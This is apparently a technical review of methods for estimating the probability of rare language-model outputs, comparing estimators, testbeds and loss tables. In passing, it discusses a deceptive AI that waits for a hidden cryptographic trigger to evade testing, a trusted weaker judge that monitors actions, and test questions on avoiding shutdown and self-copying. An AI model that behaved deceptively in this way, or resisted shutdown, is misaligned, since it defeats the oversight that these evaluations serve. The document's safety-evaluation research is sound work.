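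None of these would catch everything. A deceptive system might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers who cannot solve the puzzle will struggle to build a distribution that gives the solution more than a negligible probability.

Wide distributions can also cause false alarms, because they contain strange inputs on which a harmless model may do something that looks bad. The Center's essay imagines a weaker, trusted AI system judging whether an action is catastrophic. Specially altered pictures can fool image classifiers, and some harmless actions might fool this judge in the same way. Suppose such mistakes give a harmless model a measured catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁰, while deception would add only 10⁻¹⁴. Even a perfect estimator would then give almost the same estimate for a harmless model and a deceptive one. The Center hopes that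 the real gap would be much larger, because catastrophic actions are complex and a system is unlikely to take one by accident. That seems plausible for the actions themselves, but it doesn't make the judge more reliable.

The testbed has no false alarms because it is always clear which token has the top score. It therefore tests whether a method can estimate a small probability, but not whether anyone could build a wide distribution on which that probability would be informative.

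### How the results vary between distributions

In the 2024 results, the input distribution often matters more than the choice between the two importance sampling methods. The four-layer model has the clearest examples. The last row of this table is calculated from the published averages:

| Inputs to the four-layer model | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| icl | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| spanish | 1.66 | 2.19 |
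| Average of all eight | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Average without icl | 1.87 | 1.61 |

An estimator that was three times too high on half the targets and three times too low on the rest would score about 0.5. To score 2.30, it would have to be off by a factor of 20 in each direction, which is hardly better than guessing a constant. MHIS is therefore quite accurate on icl, while ITGIS is nearly useless there. ITGIS does better than MHIS on spanish. About half of MHIS's overall lead on the four-layer model comes from icl.

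The hardest distributions differ between methods, so the large spread can't be explained only by some distributions being much harder than others. Hilton suggested that possible explanation when a listener asked about the spread. In Parulekar and Liu's results with α = 1.5, QLD has its highest loss on camel and its lowest on english in all three models. GA-AMLS does well on camel, with losses of 13 to 28 against QLD's 91 to 126, and has its worst results on hex. Parulekar and Liu attribute its failures on hex mainly to a poor fit between its assumed tails and the real activations.

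A single input distribution can strongly affect how two methods compare on average loss. GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model, but two thirds of GA-AMLS's total loss comes from hex. Without hex, GA-AMLS would clearly win, with an average loss of 19 against 52 for QLD.

### Single tokens and interactions

Wu and Hilton attribute the relative performance of ITGIS and MHIS to whether a target depends on the separate effects of single tokens or on interactions between tokens. In the invented "violin" example, two particular words both have to appear. ITGIS can handle this by making both words more common, as long as the gradient shows that each of them helps. But suppose the model output "violin" whenever the two R words were the same. No word would be useful at either position without its match at the other, so ITGIS would have nothing to favour. MHIS scores whole inputs, so it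 could favour the matching pairs.

If interactions matter more in larger models, ITGIS should lose ground as the models grow. The 2024 averages fit, since ITGIS's loss rises with model size and MHIS's shows no such rise. The icl results in the 2026 comparison fit even better:

| icl, shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 37.7 | 26.3 | 940 |
| MHIS | 219 | 97.0 | 38.9 |

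ITGIS performs much better than the other estimators on the two smaller models but fails on the largest. A deeper model might start to combine information from several positions, particularly when the input is a pattern of letters and words.

The chosen temperatures also suggest that following the single-token scores more closely made the estimates worse. Wu and Hilton chose T for each cell from nine values between 0.2 and 5, using more common tokens outside the band. For ITGIS on the four-layer model, they chose 5.00 for hex and 3.34 for icl, the two highest values available. At T = 5, a score five logits higher raises a token's sampling probability relative to another's by a factor of only 2.7. An even higher temperature might have worked better on hex.

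All of this evidence is indirect. Neither paper measures how much of a target's logit comes from single tokens and how much from interactions, so the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. A win for MHIS can be attributed to strong interactions and a win for ITGIS to weak ones. In the 2026 results, MHIS beats ITGIS on hex and colon even in the one-layer model. This is consistent with the explanation, since tokens can interact in a single layer, but the explanation would not have predicted it.

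Alternatively, MHIS may do badly on spanish because its random walks cover too little of the input space, whatever the model does with the tokens, and this could explain at least some of the pattern. Each walk takes 3,072 steps and changes at most one token per step. In spanish, every position can vary and has a long list of possible tokens, whereas in icl most of the prompt is fixed and only nine words and perhaps the final letter can vary.

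Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to run MHIS on spanish with much longer walks and see whether its loss falls. The other is to approximate each target's logit by a sum of single-token effects and check whether ITGIS does worst where that approximation is poorest. This second experiment could use the existing models and targets and need no new reference run.

### Development and held-out distributions

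Wu and Hilton used four distributions for development (hex, camel, colon and if) and kept caps, english, spanish and icl for the final test. The first four consist of code and code-like strings, while the other four are closer to natural language. This makes the test harder than a random split would, because a method tailored to the quirks of code should do noticeably worse on Spanish words.

They report that the results were "qualitatively the same" on both halves. This is good evidence that they had not tuned their methods' design to the first four distributions, and that the overall ranking (importance sampling, then QLD, then GLD) wasn't specific to code. It is weaker evidence about methods that performed similarly. On the two-layer model, ITGIS beat MHIS on one half and lost to it on the other, so a tester with only four distributions could have reported either as the winner.

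The last four distributions were also used for some tuning. The temperatures for ITGIS and MHIS were set separately for each of them, as was the curve that corrects every method's estimates before scoring. Choosing a temperature on common tokens is reasonable, since a user could do the same with a new distribution. But a user could not fit the curve, because that requires the reference probabilities of rare targets. The split therefore tested the design of each method, with its settings adjusted again for every distribution.

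Parulekar and Liu used the same eight distributions and the same split. They ran GA-AMLS only on the first four until they had settled its design. These averages, calculated from their losses for each distribution with α = 1.5, show the two halves separately:

| Layers | Distributions | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four | 294 | 317 | 71.1 | 17.9 |
| 1 | Last four | 156 | 595 | 63.5 | 16.7 |
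| 2 | First four | 642 | 429 | 63.9 | 80.1 |
| 2 | Last four | 244 | 477 | 43.4 | 21.5 |
| 4 | First four | 866 | 437 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| 4 | Last four | 547 | 324 | 42.8 | 14.2 |

GA-AMLS does better on the last four distributions than on the first four at every model size, so the results show no sign that its designers overfitted it to the development half. On the two larger models, the difference is mostly due to hex, one of the first four. On the two-layer model, two rankings reverse between the halves. MHIS does better than ITGIS on the first four distributions and worse on the last four, and the same is true of QLD compared with GA-AMLS.

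By 2026, though, the last four distributions were no longer as blind a test as in 2024, because Wu and Hilton had published every method's loss on each of them 21 months earlier. Anyone designing a new method could see where QLD was weak and how importance sampling behaved, and choose an approach accordingly, without running the new method on the held-out half. Parulekar and Liu may not have done this deliberately, and their precaution still guards against the cruder mistake of adjusting a method until its held-out score improves. But the held-out half becomes a little more like a development set with each new paper that starts from the published results.

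The reuse kept the results comparable and saved 24 reference runs. Adding one new distribution for all three models would take about 13 billion model calls, which is feasible at this size. The organisers could make the test blind again by keeping the new distribution secret until the competing teams had submitted their code.

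## Testbeds where the rare event is a whole completion

In Wu and Hilton's testbed, only the input is random. Chatbots usually sample their answers as well, so a model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. Several groups have tested estimators on events of this kind, where the target is a property of the whole completion, meaning all the text the model writes in response to a prompt.

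### Chance in the input and chance in the sampling

Let q(x) be the probability that a completion sampled for the prompt x shows the target behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of x. If prompts come from an input distribution D, the overall probability of the behaviour is the average of q(x) over D. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the overall probability is the share of inputs for which q(x) is 1. Wu and Hilton estimate that share, while Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate q(x).

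Suppose a model's overall probability of giving a harmful answer is one in a million. This could be because one prompt in a million always produces the answer, or because every prompt produces it one time in a million. In both cases, the chance of at least one harmful answer over a million queries is 63 per cent. In the first case, developers can look for the prompt and block it, but anyone else who finds it can get the harmful answer every time. In the second, developers have no specific prompt to block, and a user can get the answer by repeating any prompt enough times.

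Jones and colleagues define three measures, two of which distinguish these cases. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It is 1 if the queries include the single bad prompt, but one in a million if the risk is evenly spread. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. It is one in a million with the single bad prompt and zero with the even spread. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries yields the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It is 63 per cent in both cases.

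Their own method forecasts the largest values of q(x) in a large deployment from a small set of test queries. It takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolates, assuming that −log q shrinks as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top query in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top in 100,000.

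In a 2026 forum post on predicting rare failures, Pernice and Aranguri comment that this pattern may reflect differences among the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation. That seems right. It isn't an objection to forecasts about a stream of prompts, but a good forecast of this kind is little evidence that anyone can estimate q(x) for a single prompt.

A newer method, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), samples prompts and responses together and works through sets of increasingly severe pairs until it reaches the target behaviour. The estimated probability could be small because the prompts are rare or because the responses are, though the pairs collected along the way may help to tell which.

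### What counts as the behaviour

When the target is a single token, comparing the logits shows whether the event happened. A full completion needs a different rule, and the five studies use very different ones.

Jones and colleagues mostly used one fixed sentence as the target output for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. One pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a 12-token sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹² if each token has a probability of 0.1. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so in a smaller experiment they sampled full answers and counted those containing a keyword specific to the substance. They also wrote 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, where the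 probability of the misaligned option can again be computed exactly.

Angell and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to score each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. For sycophancy and hallucination, another judge gives separate scores out of 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counts only if both reach 50. Pernice and Aranguri also use a judge to decide whether the model complied.

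When a behaviour is very rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as with the trusted judge in the Alignment Research Center's essay. Comparing an estimator with its reference can't reveal this, because both use the same judge and can produce the same wrong number.

A formula avoids that problem. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories and ask how often it writes text that is hard to read. They use a standard readability index,

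4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

where higher means harder. Anyone can compute it without error, but it doesn't always pick out what its name suggests. Many of the highest-scoring completions were highly repetitive, including one in which the syllable "ru" repeats more than 50 times. The index treats this as a very long word. Their second target is a completion with an extremely high or low probability under the model itself.

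Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define the event as a score at or above a threshold, where the score typically comes from a learned evaluator. One of their tasks is generating toxic stories. Raising the threshold makes the event rarer, so a tester can adjust the difficulty of one task almost continuously, whereas single-token targets have whatever probabilities the model gives them.

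### Which prompts

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreak. For each of the two other traits, they used 20 harmless but leading questions. Pernice and Aranguri began with 200 requests from a similar benchmark, HarmBench. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of their 19 questions and removed those that already contained the keyword. For the multiple-choice questions, they generated about 100,000 versions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

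Dorman and colleagues used the opening of a story about a rhinoceros as their main prompt, then tried four more openings, ranging from the easiest to the hardest to read among the longer stories in their dataset. For these four, they pushed the sampling towards extreme scores as strongly as for the main prompt, but took half as many steps at each strength. On one of the four, their method reached no further into the low readability scores than ordinary sampling did. Settings that suit one prompt may therefore fail on another, and a study with a single prompt would not detect this.

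The wording of a request can also greatly change how rare a harmful answer is. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary, non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request for ways to demean someone, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most effective paraphrase. The rarity of a benchmark item therefore depends partly on how it happened to be phrased. A testbed could include several paraphrases of each request to vary the rarity while keeping the behaviour roughly constant.

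They also used the paraphrases to test forecasts for unseen queries. They put 30 per cent of the 7,725 paraphrases in an evaluation set and the rest in a simulated deployment set. Estimates from the evaluation set accurately predicted the worst cases in the deployment set. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request has paraphrases in both sets, and predicting results for entirely new requests would be harder. The same estimator also produced the probabilities in both sets.

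### How the estimators reach rare completions

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the output. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the harmful answers to correct for the change. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply them to all the requests.

Pernice and Aranguri blend the model with a less safe variant in different proportions. They measure the compliance rate of the blends that comply often, and find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model. They extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. If the rate were 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent at three evenly spaced blends, and the original model were two more steps away, the estimate would be one in 100,000.

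Dorman and colleagues use a method closer to MHIS, but it walks through completions rather than inputs. Each step cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The walk always accepts a new version with a more extreme score, and accepts a less extreme one with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss in score. They run the walk with increasingly strong biases toward extreme scores, then combine the results and correct for the biases.

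Liu and colleagues draw every token from the original model but devote more computation to promising beginnings. Suppose they start 1,000 stories, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and after some tokens ten of them look likely to turn toxic. The method might then continue 500 copies of those ten and 500 of the other 990. The promising group keeps its total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies now has a weight of 0.00002. After several such rounds, the estimate is the total weight of the stories that end above the threshold. It is unbiased even if the method picks the wrong beginnings, although its variance may then be large. The same stories can also give an unbiased estimate for a different threshold. Liu and colleagues contrast this with methods that construct a modified distribution to sample from, which include their group's own Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo of August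 2026.

The table compares the designs. The last column gives the smallest nonzero reference probability that each design could produce, except for Liu and colleagues, where it gives the smallest on the toxic-story task.

| Study | Prompts | Behaviours | Models | Smallest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, exact probabilities | 100,000 per question | 19 fixed answers; 107 multiple-choice questions | 4; 1 | No limit |
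| Jones and colleagues, sampled answers | 10,000 | Keywords for some of the 19 questions | 1 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 500 |
| Angell and colleagues | 313; 20 per trait | Harmful answers; sycophancy and hallucination | 5; 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | 1, plus 4 for comparison | Readability; probability of the text | 1 | About 1 in 4 million |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 200 before filtering | Compliance with harmful requests | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
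| Liu and colleagues | Fixed for each estimate | Toxic stories and other safety tasks | Small and large | About 1 in 11,000 |

### Keeping only what brute force can confirm

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ turns up about once in every 1/μ ordinary completions. A usable sampled reference needs more than one occurrence. Liu and colleagues suggest around a million samples for an event with probability 10⁻⁵, which would give about ten occurrences and a relative error of roughly 30 per cent. Testers on a limited budget are therefore tempted to keep only the prompts on which the behaviour is common enough to count.

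Angell and colleagues did this openly. They write that they needed prompts with a "non-negligible probability" of misbehaviour so that brute force could provide a benchmark. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request and left out of the comparison every request with no harmful answer among them. The last column here follows from their published percentages:

| Model | Requests with a harmful top-token answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples | Requests left out |
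|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The first two columns show how much a test with deterministic outputs can miss. The last column shows that the comparison covers nearly every request for the least safe model but fewer than a fifth of requests for the safest. Yet rare-event methods are most needed for safe models.

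The filter also distorts some of the references that remain. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference is at least 10⁻⁴, and a perfect estimator will seem to be at least ten times too low. Wu and Hilton's testbed has a milder form of this bias at its lower limit, because it requires at least five occurrences, while this filter requires only one.

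The main finding, that importance sampling matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, is therefore well supported for probabilities of about one in 1,000 and has some support at one in 10,000. There is no reference value to compare with the estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. It might be right, but if the altered model seldom produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give, an estimate from 1,000 samples could be far too low without any sign of the error.

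Pernice and Aranguri handle the zeros better. They kept only the requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 attempts, then split these into a group with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts and a group with none, so the zeros stay in the test. The score is the chance that an estimator ranks a random request from the first group above a random request from the second. By this score, their method matches ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer completions.

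A ranking score doesn't test the probabilities themselves, because dividing every estimate by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged. The first filter is also lenient. A request with a 1 per cent compliance rate has a 37 per cent chance of passing it, so some of the "rare" requests may be only mildly rare. The group with no compliance could contain probabilities as different as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The post begins with harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million completions, but the post's reference data can't show whether the straight line continues that far.

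The toxic-story task also tests events that are more common than the one used to motivate it. Liu and colleagues also start from a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, but the reference probabilities for this task range from 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.56 × 10⁻⁴. Their proof that the estimates are unbiased holds at any rarity, but it does not guarantee that a particular run will be close to the truth, because an unbiased method can still return zero almost every time.

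Jones and colleagues did not need brute force for their fixed sentences, so they could include extremely improbable ones. But to check a forecast for a deployment, they had to generate the deployment's queries, so they never forecast to more than 1,000 times the size of the test set. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000, they were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50.

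With sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Here they had selected in the opposite direction, dropping questions for which an early prompt already succeeded at least half the time. But with at most 500 answers per prompt, every measured probability above zero lay between 0.002 and 1, which leaves much less room for error than the fixed sentences did. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The forecast was more accurate than that, but it concerned prompts that are rarely drawn and often succeed when they are.

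Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities far too small for brute force to confirm. They sampled 4.2 million completions directly, which is enough to check the common part of the distribution, and used their own method for the tails. They could check the tail estimates only internally, for example with confidence intervals from repeated walks and a comparison with walks half as long. Such checks can fail to reveal an error, because walks that all miss the same kind of completion would still agree with one another. In some parts of the tails, doubling the walk length changed the estimate by nearly as much as the estimate itself, and they conclude that these values are probably of the right order of magnitude. Dorman (2026), in a talk also called *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, put the improvement over direct sampling at a factor of 10⁸, a figure that direct sampling could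 hardly verify.

Their method also restricts the choice of behaviour, because it needs a score that changes gradually as the walk gets closer to the behaviour. For a yes-or-no property such as "unsafe", they suggest a substitute such as a count of suspicious words. A tester who includes only behaviours with a good substitute will leave out those that appear without warning.

### Realism and exact references

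These designs are much closer to the failures that developers worry about. The models include widely used chatbots, the requests are in ordinary language, and the answers are sampled as they would be in use. Researchers don't need to assume that input tokens are independent, because most of the studies fix the prompt and the others can generate prompts with a language model.

The main drawback of these testbeds is that precise reference probabilities require far more sampling. In Wu and Hilton's testbed, one run of 4.3 billion inputs per cell provides references for the whole vocabulary. With fixed prompts, every prompt needs its own run. Giving all 313 StrongREJECT requests references as fine as those for single tokens would take about 1.3 trillion completions per model, each many tokens long and judged separately. Even then, errors in the judge's verdicts would limit accuracy at the lowest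 probabilities.

A tester could recover some of the precision by defining the event as a completion that begins with any of several fixed sentences. As long as none of these sentences is the beginning of another, the event's exact probability is the sum of theirs. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences to test forecasts across prompts, but such sentences could also test methods that sample completions for one prompt. These targets would be nearly as artificial as single tokens, but they would provide exact reference probabilities at 10⁻¹². An estimator that failed on them would be hard to trust on equally rare harmful answers.

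## Grouping targets by difficulty

An average over hundreds of targets can hide that an estimator does well on one kind of target and badly on another, so testers also compare methods on easier and harder groups. The obvious way to group targets is by rarity, because the reference run measures it for every token. But other factors also make a probability hard to estimate, and a target that is hard for one estimator may be easy for another.

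### What makes a target hard

The error of plain sampling depends only on how rare the target is. The other estimators all exploit some structure in the model or its activations, so their errors also depend on whether the target has that structure.

Liu and colleagues gave four estimators 1,024 samples each to estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests. For hate and harassment, where the reference probability was 3.8 per cent, the relative errors were 79, 44, 46 and 16 per cent. Disinformation was rarer, at 2.6 per cent, but every method had a lower error, at 54, 31, 32 and 14 per cent respectively. The smaller gaps could be chance, since there were only five runs per method. All four methods had their largest errors on illegal goods, where the probability was 0.25 per cent, so a tenfold difference in rarity did affect accuracy.

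A target can also be difficult because the inputs that trigger it are hard to find. Importance sampling can find the two-word "violin" combination described earlier one word at a time if each word raises the target's logit on its own. But a model might output an equally rare target only when a checksum of the whole input equals one particular value out of 100 million. Changing any word scrambles the checksum, so there are no partial matches to guide a search. Wu and Hilton see such hidden triggers as a basic problem for importance sampling. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find the trigger, but it needs some sign of the target in the activations of ordinary inputs. If the model computes the checksum and reacts only to an exact match, there may be no such sign.

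For activation methods, a target is also hard if the real activations differ from the distribution the method assumes. GA-AMLS assumes a particular shape for the tails, and QLD assumes that its two parts are independent. A target with unusual tails can therefore be hard for GA-AMLS but easy for QLD, which doesn't model their shape.

### How evenly the event depends on QLD's two parts

QLD has a further source of difficulty, which would remain even if its two parts were perfectly independent. It gains its advantage over plain sampling by recombining them, and this helps most when both contribute equally to the event. Wu and Hilton work out how many samples it needs in three idealised cases. The last column applies their results to the rarest targets in the testbed:

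| What decides the event | Samples needed | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| One part alone | p⁻¹ | 1 billion |
| Both parts, unequally | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |
| Both parts equally | p^(−1/2) | About 32,000 |

The exponents can all be obtained from one calculation. Suppose that both parts follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ and τ, and that the event happens when their sum passes a threshold. The largest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. QLD can pair the largest value of one part with the largest of the other, so its sums reach about (σ + τ)√(2 ln n). An event of probability p begins at about √(σ² + τ²) × √(2 ln(1/p)). Setting the two equal gives

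n = p^(−(σ² + τ²)/(σ + τ)²).

The exponent is −1/2 if σ = τ, −5/9 if one part varies twice as much as the other, and −1 if one part doesn't vary at all.

QLD's budget was chosen to reach the whole band, but it does so only for evenly split events. With the two-to-one split, the lowest probability it can reach is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, just inside the band. If one part alone determines the event, QLD can reach no lower than plain sampling. Two equally rare targets can therefore need very different numbers of samples.

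These are the numbers of samples needed for a first success, and an accurate estimate can take many more. With the two-to-one split, most of the event's probability comes from values of the larger part that appear only about once in p^(−4/5) samples, or about once in 16 million when p = 10⁻⁹. Until QLD has drawn that many samples, its estimate will usually be too low.

In the tests, however, QLD's estimates are mostly too high, so uneven splits are unlikely to be its main problem. Wu and Hilton also saw QLD level off when they gave it more samples, which supports this. Extra samples would eventually overcome an uneven split, but they can't correct an error caused by treating dependent parts as independent.

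### Losses by reference count

Parulekar and Liu divide the targets into five groups by reference count, pooling the eight input distributions. This table gives the average shifted-power loss in each group at the roughly symmetric setting, α = 1.5. The last column, calculated from their formula, is the loss for a zero estimate at the two ends of each group:

| Reference count | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers | Loss for a zero estimate |
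|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 138.57 | 18.15 | 108.00 | 18.49 | 95.33 | 18.62 | 33 to 69 |
| 20 to 49 | 96.12 | 18.60 | 76.03 | 17.39 | 71.55 | 16.20 | 69 to 111 |
| 50 to 199 | 72.81 | 16.20 | 50.55 | 20.72 | 44.66 | 12.31 | 111 to 227 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 34.27 | 20.66 | 36.08 | 28.36 | 33.47 | 20.49 | 227 to 726 |
| 2,000 and above | 14.43 | 13.28 | 14.88 | 89.19 | 9.92 | 30.71 | 726 to 3,377 |

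Rarer targets are harder for QLD, and its loss rises with every step towards them. In the one-layer model, the loss is 14.43 for the most common group and 138.57 for the rarest. A single estimate would receive these losses if it were about 80 times and about 5,000 times too high, respectively. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD's overestimation grows towards the rarest targets.

GA-AMLS does not show this pattern. In the one-layer model, its loss stays between 13 and 21 in all five groups and is lower than QLD's in each. In the two larger models, it does worst on the most common targets, where its losses are 89.19 and 30.71, compared with 14.88 and 9.92 for QLD. Ranking the groups from easy to hard by rarity therefore works for QLD but not for GA-AMLS.

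Part of the contrast comes from the loss function. The constant ε limits the penalty for an underestimate, and the limit is much lower for rare targets. A zero estimate has a loss of about 30 at a probability of 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 at 10⁻⁵. An estimate a thousand times too low has a loss of 26 at 10⁻⁹ and 59 at 10⁻⁵, while an estimate a thousand times too high has a loss of 59 at both. GA-AMLS makes most of the severe underestimates and QLD most of the overestimates, so the loss favors GA-AMLS in the rarest group.

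This leniency doesn't explain GA-AMLS's overall advantage. Parulekar and Liu also scored both methods by the squared error of the logarithm, which has no such limit, and GA-AMLS had the lower loss at all three model sizes. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the ranking of the two methods at α = 1.5 stayed the same. But they don't report squared log errors for each count group, so it is unclear how much of GA-AMLS's large lead on the rarest targets would remain without the limit.

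### How the mix of targets decides the result

The two methods do best on different groups, so their overall ranking depends on how many targets come from each group. This is easiest to see in the two-layer model, and the calculations below use the published losses and group sizes.

With the targets in the test, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 39.8 and QLD 53.0. (These averages count every target equally, unlike the published ones of 50.8 and 53.7.) GA-AMLS's lead of about 13 points is the sum, over the five groups, of QLD's loss minus GA-AMLS's loss, multiplied by the group's share of the targets. The same sum can be worked out for a set spread evenly over log-probability:

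| Reference count | QLD's loss minus GA-AMLS's | Share in the test | Contribution | Share if evenly spread | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 89.51 | 21.2% | 18.95 | 16.7% | 14.95 |
| 20 to 49 | 58.64 | 12.6% | 7.39 | 9.9% | 5.83 |
| 50 to 199 | 29.83 | 15.9% | 4.76 | 15.1% | 4.49 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 7.72 | 23.8% | 1.84 | 25.0% | 1.93 |
| 2,000 and above | −74.31 | 26.4% | −19.65 | 33.3% | −24.74 |
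| Lead of GA-AMLS | | | 13.3 | | 2.5 |

An even spread thus removes four fifths of the lead without changing any estimate. The remaining 2.5 points depend on the rarest group extending down to a probability of 10⁻⁹. If that group instead starts at a count of 5, the lowest a target can have, the lead is 1.0.

With a larger share of common targets, QLD would win. Suppose the other four groups keep their sizes relative to one another. Their combined average is 66.8 for QLD and 22.0 for GA-AMLS, a difference of 44.8. If s is the share of targets with counts of 2,000 or more, the methods tie when

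(1 − s) × 44.8 = s × 74.3,

which gives s = 0.38. The actual share was 26 per cent. A tester who took 40 per cent of the targets from this group would have reported QLD as the better method on the two-layer model.

Removing rare targets has a similar effect. When targets must have a reference count of at least 20, which avoids the noisiest references, QLD averages 38.3 and GA-AMLS averages 45.5. This is why GA-AMLS lost its consistent lead when Parulekar and Liu applied their filters. If the remaining targets were also spread evenly, as recommended above for a headline ranking, QLD would lead by 15 points.

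The other two models are less sensitive to the mix of groups. On the four-layer model, the most common group would have to make up 68 per cent of the targets for QLD to match GA-AMLS, and it makes up 27 per cent in the test. On the one-layer model, GA-AMLS wins in every group, so no mix of groups would put QLD ahead. A ranking that holds in every group is much stronger evidence than one that holds only on average, and a tester can check for it without new estimates.

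### The hexadecimal failures

GA-AMLS does worst on the most common targets, even though they need the least extrapolation. This is probably because it does poorly on hexadecimal strings, which make up only 8 per cent of the two-layer model's targets but account for 56 per cent of GA-AMLS's total loss when every target counts equally. In the four-layer model, they make up 7 per cent of the targets and account for 45 per cent of the loss.

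A few failures are enough to produce such figures. In the one-layer model, GA-AMLS's average loss on the most common targets is 13.28. If most of the 516 most common targets in the two-layer model were as easy, the remaining loss would total about 39,000. Each estimate close to zero adds a loss of 726 to 3,377, so between 12 and 54 of them could account for all of it. The published tables don't show how many of these failures were on hexadecimal targets. Still, the poor average on common targets probably reflects a problem with one type of input more than a general difficulty with common outputs.

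Parulekar and Liu investigated the problem by changing the tails that GA-AMLS assumes. In its usual form, the method models each rescaled coordinate of the activations with a Student-t distribution. This resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails, which become thinner as a setting called the degrees of freedom increases. With infinite degrees of freedom, it is a bell curve. They ran GA-AMLS once on each of 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model, with four different settings, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. The middle column, calculated from the standard formulas, shows how much the settings differ:

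| Degrees of freedom | Chance that a coordinate exceeds 6 | Targets underestimated at least a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 in 220 | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| 5 (used in the main tests) | About 1 in 1,100 | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| 10 | About 1 in 15,000 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Infinite (bell curve) | About 1 in 1 billion | 11 of 12 (92%) |

The targets and their reference probabilities were the same in every row, so rarity can't explain the change. If the fitted distribution makes large activations far too improbable, the method will also greatly underestimate the probability of any output that depends on them. Parulekar and Liu repeated the experiment on 12 targets each from colon and english and found that the thickness of the tails made little difference, so the same assumption about tails caused large errors on only one of the three types of input.

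They also tried a version with five degrees of freedom, in which the coordinates tend to take extreme values together, and it eliminated the one remaining hexadecimal failure. This fits the idea that GA-AMLS goes wrong partly because it treats coordinates as independent, but a change from one failure to none among 12 targets could easily be chance. The difference between 1 and 11 failures is too large to dismiss as chance.

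Parulekar and Liu found no sign that the random moves in GA-AMLS explored too little of the activation space, which was another possible cause. The share of moves accepted stayed near its intended value of 57 per cent, even in runs that ended in severe underestimates. In the runs they examined in detail, the score became nearly independent of its earlier values after about 9 to 13 moves, and the method makes 900 at each level. These checks can't rule out a region that none of the walks reached, but together with the tail experiment they make a poor fit the more likely cause.

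### Groups fixed in advance and groups of failures

The count groups depend only on the reference run, so no estimator's results affect which targets go into them. The same is true of the 240 stratified targets in Parulekar and Liu's side study of run-to-run variation. Those targets came from all eight distributions on the two-layer model, plus hexadecimal strings on the one-layer and four-layer models.

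A stress set adds 24 targets whose probabilities GA-AMLS severely underestimated, eight from each of three cells: hexadecimal strings on the two-layer model, hexadecimal strings on the four-layer model, and english on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS and QLD each ran five times on every target in both sets, for 1,320 runs per method.

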